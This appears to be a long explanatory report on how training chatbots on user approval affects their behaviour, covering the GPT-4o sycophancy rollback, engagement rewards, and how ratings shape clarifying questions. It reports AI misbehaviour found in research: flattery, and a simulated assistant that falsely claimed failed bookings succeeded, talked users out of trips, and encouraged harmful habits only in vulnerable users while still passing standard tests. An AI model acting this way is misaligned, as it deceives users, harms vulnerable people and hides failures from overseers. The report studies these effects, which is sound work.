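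In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models under every date in 2024 to look for a seasonal pattern. On multiple-choice questions, a model's accuracy differed by up to six percentage points between its best and worst dates, but showed no consistent trend over the year. A date that helped one model was no more likely than chance to help another. They didn't measure the length or completeness of answers, so their results don't quite rule out shorter answers in December. A better version of Lynch's test would use many dates from each month.

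Even if Lynch's difference was real, it can't explain most of the complaints. Wensing complained in November, before the supposed holiday. Getting an answer that is 5% shorter is also very different from getting a few examples instead of 50 lines of code. Matei Zaharia, one of the researchers behind the 2023 comparison, told CIO Dive that the gap was small and "could well just be due to chance".

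### From complaints to a release goal

The complaints most clearly affected what OpenAI set out to improve. Within two months of promising to look into a fix, the company released a model that it said was meant to address the problem, and it used the complainers' own word in the announcement. The complaints pushed towards more initiative, in the sense of finishing requested work, but they needn't have become a reward signal to do so. Someone at OpenAI could have read them, decided that unfinished code was a problem and asked the engineers to fix it.

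We don't know how the engineers went about this. They could have trained on thumbs ratings, written new examples of complete answers, or compared several candidates and released the one that omitted the least. According to the January announcement, OpenAI doesn't train on data sent through its API by default, so many programmers who used GPT-4 through tools such as Aider would have contributed complaints but no training data. OpenAI could, however, train on conversations in ChatGPT itself unless users opted out. Aider's results don't show which method OpenAI used, but they suggest that the model itself had changed, because edits to ChatGPT's system prompt wouldn't affect a test run through the API.

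The original cause is no clearer. The software bug is the most specific explanation from OpenAI employees, and they applied it only to some cases. Semafor noted that shorter answers save the company money and that OpenAI had recently paused sign-ups for its paid plan because demand exceeded capacity, but it found no evidence of a deliberate policy. OpenAI would also have wanted to save computing power before November, so that motive alone doesn't explain the timing.

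User ratings could have contributed indirectly, if OpenAI overcorrected for raters' bias towards long answers. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly suggests that later models leave things out because their training rewards concise answers. In its experiment, every combination of model and prompt produced an answer that was much shorter than requested and missed at least one required part, though the models could write the long version when prompted more strongly. The experiment measured only the omissions and didn't vary the training, so it didn't test the suggested cause.

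The evidence that OpenAI's first fix worked is also weak. On tasks designed to provoke omissions, Aider found an improvement with one edit format and a decline with the other. Those tests don't cover Altman's February statement, which was about ChatGPT and included no measurements. The complaints also continued. *Lazy GPT (4o, 4.5, 4.1, Deep Research, o3-mini, o1)* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, applies the same label to six later products and models, although by then other users were complaining that assistants did too much.

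## What happens when a chatbot is trained on user approval?

Training on approval makes a chatbot do more of whatever users like at the moment they rate it. In the best-documented case, that was flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it within three days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

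### How OpenAI trained and checked the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in a single model. They first trained the model to imitate good responses written by people or other models, then used reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources.

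A finished candidate model went through several checks. Automatic evaluations covered maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations could block a release, but most tested for harm a malicious user might cause. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company called a "vibe check". Finally, an A/B test with a small number of users compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns.

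None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out in The New York Times that Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

The April candidate combined fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The new signal seemed reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

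The company hasn't said what the primary signal was or how much weight the thumbs ratings had. But a new reward can weaken an old one without anyone touching the old one, as a simple invented case shows. Suppose that training scores each response as

total reward = primary score + w × approval score

where w is the weight on approval. A user asks about a poor business idea. A candid response gets 0.8 on the primary score and 0.4 on approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is zero, the candid response wins by 0.2. Each increase in w helps the flattering response more, and once w passes 0.4 it wins. The primary signal still favours candour by the same margin as before, but approval now outweighs it.

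Two changes that each look harmless can do damage together. In the same example, with w at 0.3, the candid response still scores 0.05 higher than the flattering one. If a change to memory makes the flattering response more personal and raises its primary score to 0.7, the candid response still scores 0.1 higher without the approval reward. With both changes, the flattering response scores 0.05 higher. Engineers who tested each change separately would find no problem. OpenAI says that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

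### The candidate called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many new versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores for A/B testing. Staff called the winner HH. According to four unnamed employees, users preferred HH's responses and returned to it more often. OpenAI has confirmed that the A/B test looked favourable, but it hasn't published the results, the size of the test or how long it ran.

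A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says that some expert testers found the model slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests, but they leave it unclear how much the people who approved the release knew.

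OpenAI released HH because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and has since called this the wrong decision. Thumbs ratings had been part of the reward in HH's training and were also among the measures in the A/B test. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should get more of them, so its ratings in the test were weak evidence of whether training on them had been a good idea. Daily return was a more independent measure, but people may also come back for flattery.

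OpenAI's most vocal users complained almost immediately after HH became public. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to go back to the March version, known internally as GG.

The complaints don't prove that the A/B test was wrong about average preferences, since people who post complaints online may not resemble the people in the test. Time probably matters too, because a compliment can make a single response more pleasant but become unbearable when repeated many times. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight, and to offer users a choice of personalities. Altman had already written that OpenAI would eventually need to offer several options, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update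 after complaints about tone* (2025) reports.

Most of the promises in OpenAI's longer account are about how it decides which models to launch rather than how it trains them. The company said it would block a launch over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It would add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would also announce even subtle updates. It had not properly announced this one because it expected users to notice little.

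Going back to GG didn't fully solve the problem. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lacked its gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced HH's behaviour to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. But if the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain why the March version was already too flattering.

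### Local user preference optimization

Reporting by The Wall Street Journal suggests an earlier cause. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that an internal shift towards one-click user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A longer version of the article, reposted by Low (2025) as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes the method. ChatGPT showed users two responses side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. The name and the description come from unnamed people involved in training the model.

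People who worked on GPT-4o also told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on user signals barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet an anonymous version did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. One person described the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. The same people said engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

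If this account is right, approval was shaping GPT-4o long before OpenAI added the thumbs reward, which would help explain GG. The April change would then have strengthened an existing tendency. The model became more popular without doing better on science tests, which fits the idea that it learned to please but doesn't prove it. A model can also become more popular by being clearer, faster to read or better at drafting emails, and reasoning tests don't measure those improvements.

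OpenAI says that it has adjusted its training so that user feedback can't have too much influence, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less effusive. Many users found it cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI was still counting on user approval that December, when Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals" in a memo declaring a "code red" over competition from Google, as Schechner and colleagues report.

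### A heart can reward goodbye

OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements, so we can't tell from its account how much the approval reward contributed. Han and colleagues ran a cleaner test at Meta, comparing three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each was a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. All three also had a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both based on paid annotators' judgements. In training, the model wrote four responses to a prompt and learned from the one that the relevant reward model scored highest.

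| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% |

Helpfulness scores fell as hearts increased, by about 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the heavy one. The scores come from a reward model that predicts what annotators would prefer, so they are only indirect evidence of human judgment. Still, users gave more hearts to a version that annotators would probably have called less helpful. Response length changed by no more than 2%, so longer answers don't explain this. The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks.

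Each arm of the live test covered at least a million prompts, but hearts are so rare that the heavy weight raised them only from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 responses. For the moderate weight, the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of less than 1% to one of almost 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, whereas one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The 28% increase under the heavy weight is much less likely to be due to chance.

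The number of hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues concluded that their reward model was probably useful only for tone and style, since it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because few people put a heart on a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to restrain the model.

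OpenAI's HH was too eager to keep people talking, while Meta's heavily trained version was too quick to say goodbye. The most likely reason is that people often give hearts when a conversation is ending, whereas OpenAI trained on other signals and then chose a candidate that people returned to. An approval reward therefore encourages whatever tends to be happening when people press the button, which can make conversations longer or shorter.

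Han and colleagues suggest that future work count hearts only for responses that already score high on helpfulness. In the business-idea example, requiring a primary score of at least 0.75 would exclude the flattering response however large w became. This minimum would prevent charm from offsetting poor advice, as it can when weighted scores are added. But the remedy depends on a helpfulness score that can detect flattery, and a reward model trained on people's judgements may reproduce some of their bias towards it.

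### What counts as engagement

Companies were using user reactions to steer social chatbots well before either of these cases. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues worked with a chatbot they had made by further training GPT-J, an open model that is tiny by today's standards, on novels. For each message, the chatbot generated several candidate replies, usually four, and a separate reward model selected the one to send. The reward model had been trained on automatic records of whether users kept writing and whether they pressed the button for a different reply. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot itself on these signals.

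In one A/B test, new users spent 30 days with a chatbot that used one of three reward models or none. The figures are changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

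The reward that lengthened conversations most raised retention the least. The reward based on predicting that users wouldn't ask for another reply hardly lengthened conversations, but it brought back about twice as many extra users. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, which is too small to explain that difference. This suggests that lengthening conversations and improving retention are partly separate goals, even on a platform built for chatting.

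Star ratings were less useful. About 84% of rated replies had the maximum four stars, so a top rating carried little information. When the reward model predicted which replies would get four stars, conversations grew by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error. When it predicted which would get at least two, they grew by 8.7%. Avoiding low-rated replies apparently lengthened conversations more than seeking top-rated ones.

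The results are all measures of engagement, so we can infer little from them about what the chatbot learned to say. The chosen replies may have been more flattering, or just more coherent. The paper is also unfinished, with an "X" in place of a few figures.

Meta later used engagement data on a much larger scale for its social characters. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Nie and colleagues developed 15 generations of the models behind them. Seven of the eight newly deployed versions they tested increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Over the project, the share of instructions that the models followed rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. This suggests that a company can increase engagement without making its models less obedient. But Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, so the project doesn't show that user signals alone would have had the same result.

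### When only some users reward bad behaviour

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what could happen if approval became the main goal of training. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. After each round of conversations, the team trained the model to give more responses like those rated highly and fewer like those rated poorly.

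In one scenario closely related to initiative, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. During training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip.

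In another scenario, which resembled therapy, most simulated users rated sound advice highly, but a minority approved when the assistant encouraged a harmful habit, such as drug use. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

It may seem odd that 2% of users could have such an effect. If the assistant had to treat everyone alike, encouraging harmful habits would pay only if

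0.02 × gain from the minority > 0.98 × loss from the majority

so the gain per person would have to be more than 49 times the loss. But if the assistant can tell the two groups apart from what they write, it loses nothing with the majority, and any gain from the minority is enough. A smaller minority provides fewer examples to learn from, which may slow the training, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

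The simulated groups were fairly easy to distinguish because the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the effect persisted when the descriptions lacked these cues. They also found harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters after similar training.

The team tried two remedies, with limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety examples made little difference in the therapy scenario, even when they formed up to three-quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking scenario the assistant stopped lying about the reservation and steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harm. When only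 2% of the users in the therapy scenario rewarded bad advice, the trained model scored no worse on these tests than the original.

These results show what a chatbot can learn from training on approval, but not how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected trouble and wrote the feedback rules themselves. Unlike Meta, they did not balance approval against a competing reward for helpfulness. The weakest part is probably the scenario in which users ask whether to do something risky, such as start smoking. The simulated users have a good experience if they go ahead, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

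Later data from real users support one assumption of the simulation, that some people approve of responses that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. When the harm seemed to have occurred, users still rated conversations that distorted their beliefs about reality above average, but rated those that distorted their value judgements or actions well below average.

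Someone who comes to believe something false may not know it and so has no reason to complain, whereas someone who acted on bad advice may already regret it. That would explain the pattern, but the ratings can't confirm it, and the kinds of conversation also differ in other ways. The ratings also don't show that any company's model has learned to single out vulnerable users.

### How far does this apply to initiative?

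HH is weak evidence that approval makes assistants take more initiative. Keeping a conversation going and validating the user are different from acting on the user's behalf. If someone proposes a soggy cereal café, a sycophantic chatbot praises the plan and perhaps asks about the menu, but it doesn't start setting up the business. Even the impulsive actions that OpenAI mentions were ones the model urged people to take rather than ones it took itself.

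OpenAI wrote in its release notes for the April update, which BGR quotes, that subtle changes had made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". That suggests the company wanted the model to lead more. But the notes give no measurements and don't connect the change to thumbs ratings, and guiding a conversation is only a modest form of initiative. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether HH completed more tasks or guessed more often than GG.

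The selection process is the part of the GPT-4o episode that applies most directly to initiative, since a candidate that did more without being asked could have won as HH did if it also brought people back. We can't tell from the episode whether it would have. Testers can also notice tone more easily than initiative. Anyone who talked to HH for a few minutes might see that it flattered them, but a tester who only chats with a model won't find out that it tends to delete rows from spreadsheets.

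In training, approval can strengthen only what the user can see. If an assistant couldn't repair column F of a spreadsheet because the sheet was locked, a user may rate a cheerful "Done!" higher than an honest account of the problem, at least until they open the file. Similarly, in the booking scenario in Williams and colleagues' simulation, the assistant learned to say it had booked the flight or to make the user want the flight less, both of which took less work than trying harder to book it.

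A company can counter this by basing the reward on a check of the result. If an assistant falsely claims to have made a reservation, the company can check whether the reservation exists and penalise the claim, whatever the user thought of it. Programming tools can likewise run code before anyone rates it. Flattery is harder to control because few automatic checks can show that praise for a business plan was undeserved. Many decisions about initiative are just as hard to check. Software can confirm that an assistant sent an email, but not that the user would have wanted it sent without seeing a draft, so the company may have little evidence except the user's reaction.

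## Do user signals teach assistants to ask fewer questions?

Ratings of single responses can teach an assistant to guess when it ought to ask. Suppose a user writes "add up my sales for March", and the assistant can't tell whether to subtract refunds. Suppose also that users rate a correct guess 1, a wrong guess 0 and a clarifying question 0.3, because the question is reasonable but doesn't give them a total. If the assistant has a probability p of guessing right, guessing gets an average rating of p, so training on these ratings favours guessing whenever p is above 0.3.

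Now suppose users rate the whole conversation when it ends. A correct guess is still worth 1. Asking and then getting the total right is worth 0.8, because the user had to answer a question first. A wrong guess that the user has to notice and correct is worth 0.2. On average, guessing earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8p

which is more than 0.8 only if p is above 0.75. An assistant that is 60% sure about the refunds earns 0.6 by guessing and 0.3 by asking when users rate one response at a time. When they rate the conversation, it earns 0.68 by guessing and 0.8 by asking. Anywhere between 0.3 and 0.75, the single rating rewards the worse choice.

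The range widens if users can't always recognise a wrong guess. If half of the wrong totals look right and get a 1, guessing earns 0.5 + 0.5p per response, which is more than asking earns even when the assistant has no idea about the refunds.

This problem comes from when users give the rating, so it affects some user signals more than others. Thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices usually concern one response. Retention reflects everything that happened to the user, including the wrong total. A company that counted messages per conversation would reward questions, since each one brings a reply.

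### What preference training did to questions

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experimental test in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write a replacement. GPT-4 then picked out clarifying questions and follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the asker has already understood.

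Teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3.5. Emotional supporters did so in 3.1% of theirs, while GPT-3.5 never did in that role. The supporters also asked follow-up questions in 28% of messages, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5, but in the English lessons teachers and GPT-3.5 asked them at nearly the same rate.

To find out whether training was responsible, the team tested openly available models. They took a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to follow instructions by imitating examples and trained it further on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. They also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback with either DPO, which learns directly from such pairs, or PPO, which uses a reward model. The table shows the agreement (kappa) between each model and the human supporter on when to ask a clarifying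 question in the emotional support conversations, before and after preference training.

| Model and method | Follow-up questions | Clarifying questions | Agreement on when to clarify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 20.0% → 16.0% | 0.5% → 0.9% | 0.12 → 0.10 |
| Llama, DPO | 15.2% → 11.2% | 2.2% → 2.1% | 0.14 → 0.05 |
| Llama, PPO | 15.2% → 12.1% | 2.2% → 2.6% | 0.14 → 0.07 |

Follow-up questions fell by 20% to 26% in all three comparisons. The rate of clarifying questions rose in two comparisons and dropped slightly in the third. Each model wrote roughly 1,100 messages, so these rates amount to between 5 and 28 clarifying questions, too few to tell much about the direction of the change. Agreement with the human supporters got worse in every comparison, and in the Mistral model it declined as preference training went on. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this training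 makes models ask at the wrong moments than that it makes them ask fewer clarifying questions.

The preference data may explain the drop in follow-ups. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Training on these pairs mildly discourages a model from asking questions. But Shaikh and colleagues counted questions of any kind, and evaluators may have rejected some responses with questions for other faults. UltraFeedback is also synthetic, so its preferences don't come from people using a product. The Llama models learned from people's judgements, but not from the reactions of a commercial assistant's customers.

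### How often assistants ask in real conversations

The claim that models clarify a third as often as humans often comes from a later study of chat logs, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025). The study used GPT-4o-mini to label messages from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models. The models clarified in 2% of their messages, and the humans, who were the models' own users, clarified in 6% of theirs. A user who gets a confusing answer has reasons to clarify that an assistant doesn't.

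In a third collection, a person played the assistant and also clarified in only 2% of messages. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that models ask less often than a human in the same role. The models may still have needed to ask more, since users corrected them in 18% of messages and the human assistant in 3%. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human. A long answer can cover several possible meanings of a request, so the assistant neither asks which one the user meant nor chooses one itself.

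Corrections also tended to follow other corrections. In WildChat, about 12% of users' opening messages corrected or rephrased something, or restarted an earlier attempt, but after one such message the chance that the next would do the same was 30%. A bad first guess by the assistant might lead to more corrections, but a hard request would produce the same pattern.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. The right response to each request is to clarify, to ask a follow-up or to do neither, depending on what the user did later in the original conversation. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right response 23% of the time on average, below the 33% expected from random choice. They almost never asked questions, so they were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question but only 2% of the others.

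Some of the test's answers are debatable, which weakens that result. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as a request that needs clarification, yet many people would be content with a list of common causes. A follow-up request doesn't show that a question at the start would have served the user better. The models tested are also old by now, and some newer ones don't share their reluctance to ask questions.

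### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

If assistants guess because raters judge one response at a time, training them on how the conversation turns out should make them ask more questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi tried this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), using factual queries that people had typed into Google. They speculate that annotators who see only the next response prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question.

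Their method scores a clarifying question in four steps:

1. The model asks its question about an ambiguous query, such as one that could refer to either kind of football.
2. Several simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, reply to it.
3. The model answers each of them.
4. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted.

A direct answer's score is the share of users it satisfies. If a clarifying question gets the same score, training prefers the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. The results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters are given as F1 scores, which measure how well the final answers match those that different users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

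| Version | Queries on which it asks | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 0% | 24.8 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 100% | 31.5 |
| Always asks, trained with a standard reward model | 100% | 30.9 |
| Always asks, trained on final answers | 100% | 36.5 |
| Chooses, before preference training | 40% | 28.2 |
| Chooses, trained on final answers | 57% | 29.1 |

The standard reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single responses, did not help teach Llama 3 which questions to ask. Training on final answers helped a good deal. With Llama 2, the standard reward model helped somewhat, but only about a third as much as training on final answers did.

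The last two rows are the most relevant to whether an assistant asks at all. Training on final answers made all three models in the study ask more often. Llama 2 went from asking on 12% of queries to asking on 56%. The study didn't include a version that could choose whether to ask and that learned from single ratings, so we can't tell whether single ratings would have made the model ask less often or had no effect.

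The evaluation also understated the burden of asking questions, because the simulated users knew exactly which answer they wanted and F1 doesn't penalize the extra turn. And asking more often didn't mean asking on the right queries. The version of Llama 2 that chose when to ask agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate.

### What happened when real people used such a model

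*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to longer tasks and then tested it on people. For each response in training, it simulated the next few turns of the conversation and gave them a score that combined task success, a language model's judgement of how engaging the conversation was, and a penalty for length.

One of their examples closely matches the sum at the start of this section. A simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response writes it immediately, but also converts the text to lower case and drops common words, which the user never requested. The other first asks about the user's preferences. A language model that rated each response for helpfulness gave the first a higher rating, but the score based on simulated future turns was higher for the second. In this example, only the response that asked led to working code.

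In the user study, 201 people recruited online wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants based on the same small Llama model: the ordinary version, a version with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions, and CollabLLM. With CollabLLM, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time than with the ordinary version. Participants rated the conversation every three turns. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings of the ordinary version fell, while ratings of both versions that asked questions rose.

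People don't necessarily rate an assistant lower for asking questions, at least when they rate it after several turns. Wu and colleagues' study is the best evidence here that user ratings can favour questions, but its design made that more likely. Participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so an assistant that could have finished in two couldn't save them time. The training also rewarded engagement directly. In simulations, the same reward components worked less well when applied only to the immediate response, so taking later turns into account seems to have helped. The researchers didn't test the immediate-response version on people.

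The prompted assistant shows that an indiscriminate preference for questions can annoy users and slow them down. One participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over", and people finished 15.6% faster with CollabLLM. CollabLLM also asked unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it sought clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the ordinary model, but also on about 28% of clear ones, up from about 10%.

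### Agents that ask too much and too little

Prompting still has this weakness in newer work on agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with software tools. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Their training method therefore uses two rewards. The first depends on whether the query really was ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask. The second teaches it how, by measuring

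gain = log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

where P comes from a fixed reference model. If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. A polite question whose reply changes nothing earns zero. Thumbs ratings can't easily separate the two, because the user may not know which of their replies the assistant needed. But this reward requires a known correct answer, which a company rarely has for an ordinary conversation.

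Current models also differ in whether they tend to ask too much or too little. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with some information removed and let them question a simulated user. Among trials where the agent asked anything, a language model judged that GPT-5.2 had asked too much in 38%, while Google's Gemini models had most often asked too little, in 31%. Across all models, the judge found that agents had asked too little in 26% of trials with questions, and in 48% of those where the agent also failed the task. These figures exclude trials where the agent guessed without asking anything, so they probably understate how often models ask too little.

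Companies weigh user signals differently and also train their models on other things. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned at one point to ask more questions, because asking let it avoid a penalty for risky code. GPT-5.2 would be a surprising exception only if user signals pushed every company's models towards fewer questions and little else mattered.

Other tests still find models that ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a study of ten models in which this tendency got worse as conversations grew longer, and another in which agents tended to make up missing details that a tool needed. A benchmark's scoring can also encourage agents to ask too much or too little. If it counts only finished tasks, agents get no credit for sparing the user a pointless question. HiL-Bench, one of the tests that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) surveys, penalises agents both for asking too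 much and for failing to ask when they should.

### Instructions about asking

Companies can also change how often an assistant asks questions by writing instructions into its system prompt. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, so outsiders can compare versions. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that the April 2026 version has a section on acting versus clarifying that the February one didn't. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that when a request leaves out minor details, people usually want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask at the start only if it can't answer without the missing information, for example because the user mentions an attachment that isn't there. It should also try its tools before asking the person to look something up, and finish a task once it has begun.

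The new prompt clearly calls for more initiative, in both guessing and finishing, but this doesn't show whether Opus 4.7 asks fewer questions than Opus 4.6 did. Developers often add an instruction to correct something a model does too much, so training may have made the new model more likely to ask questions, and the prompt may only have offset that. Willison similarly presumes that Anthropic dropped a rule against actions in asterisks from the same prompt because the new model no longer needed it. A researcher could measure the new section's effect by running Opus 4.7 on the same ambiguous requests with and without it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these prompts don't apply to the API, so software built on Claude doesn't inherit the instruction.

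The user siddh, in *chatgpt*, posted what appears to be ChatGPT's system prompt for GPT-5, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. The prompt allows at most one necessary clarifying question, at the start of a response, and bans closing offers such as "would you like me to". It also includes the instruction "If the next step is obvious, do it." The ban on offers may matter more for initiative than the limit on questions, because an assistant that would have offered to write three examples now has to write them or leave them out.

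OpenAI's advice to developers is on firmer ground, since the company publishes it. It hasn't moved steadily in one direction:

- OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* offers wording for developers who want fewer clarifying questions, and tells the model never to hand back to the user because it is uncertain.
- OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests that, when a question is ambiguous, the model ask one to three precise questions or set out two or three interpretations with its assumptions labelled.
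- OpenAI's *prompt guidance* for the GPT-6.2 models warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear, which is closer to a permission prompt than to a clarifying question.

The first two are optional texts for different problems, and a developer could use either with the same model. The third describes a model's default behavior, which OpenAI presents as something a developer might want to change. This suggests that a newer model can be more hesitant than OpenAI's customers would like.

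None of these texts includes the company's reasons for writing it. User complaints, an A/B test, staff opinions or the cost of extra turns could each have led to Anthropic's new section. Anthropic says only that it updates the prompts to improve Claude's responses. In the same April prompt, it also tells Claude not to try to draw another message out of someone who wants to stop, an instruction that a company seeking only longer conversations wouldn't have written. To make a stronger case that user data influenced the section, we would need a record of the tests or complaints Anthropic considered before adding it.

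### When guessing is the better choice

Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons to discourage some questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that extra questions in software tasks can waste the user's effort without improving the result, partly because the replies add irrelevant material to the model's context. Users also can't always answer. Someone who has never thought about refunds may not know whether they want them subtracted from a total until they see one that looks wrong.

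An attempt can help that person more than a question would. The assistant could subtract the refunds, say so in one line, and also give the total before refunds. OpenAI's *gpt 5 for coding cheatsheet* similarly recommends choosing the most reasonable assumption, going ahead, and recording the assumption for the user, because "you can always adjust later".

How good this advice is depends on the cost of adjusting. In the invented example, let r be the value of a wrong guess followed by a repair. With asking still worth 0.8, guessing is better when

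p > (0.8 − r) ÷ (1 − r)

The original r of 0.2 gives the threshold of 75%. If the user can fix a wrong total with one click, r might be 0.6, and the assistant should guess whenever it is more than 50% sure. Once r reaches 0.8, asking is never better than guessing. But if a wrong guess permanently deletes sales records, r might be −2, and the assistant should guess only when it is more than 93% sure.

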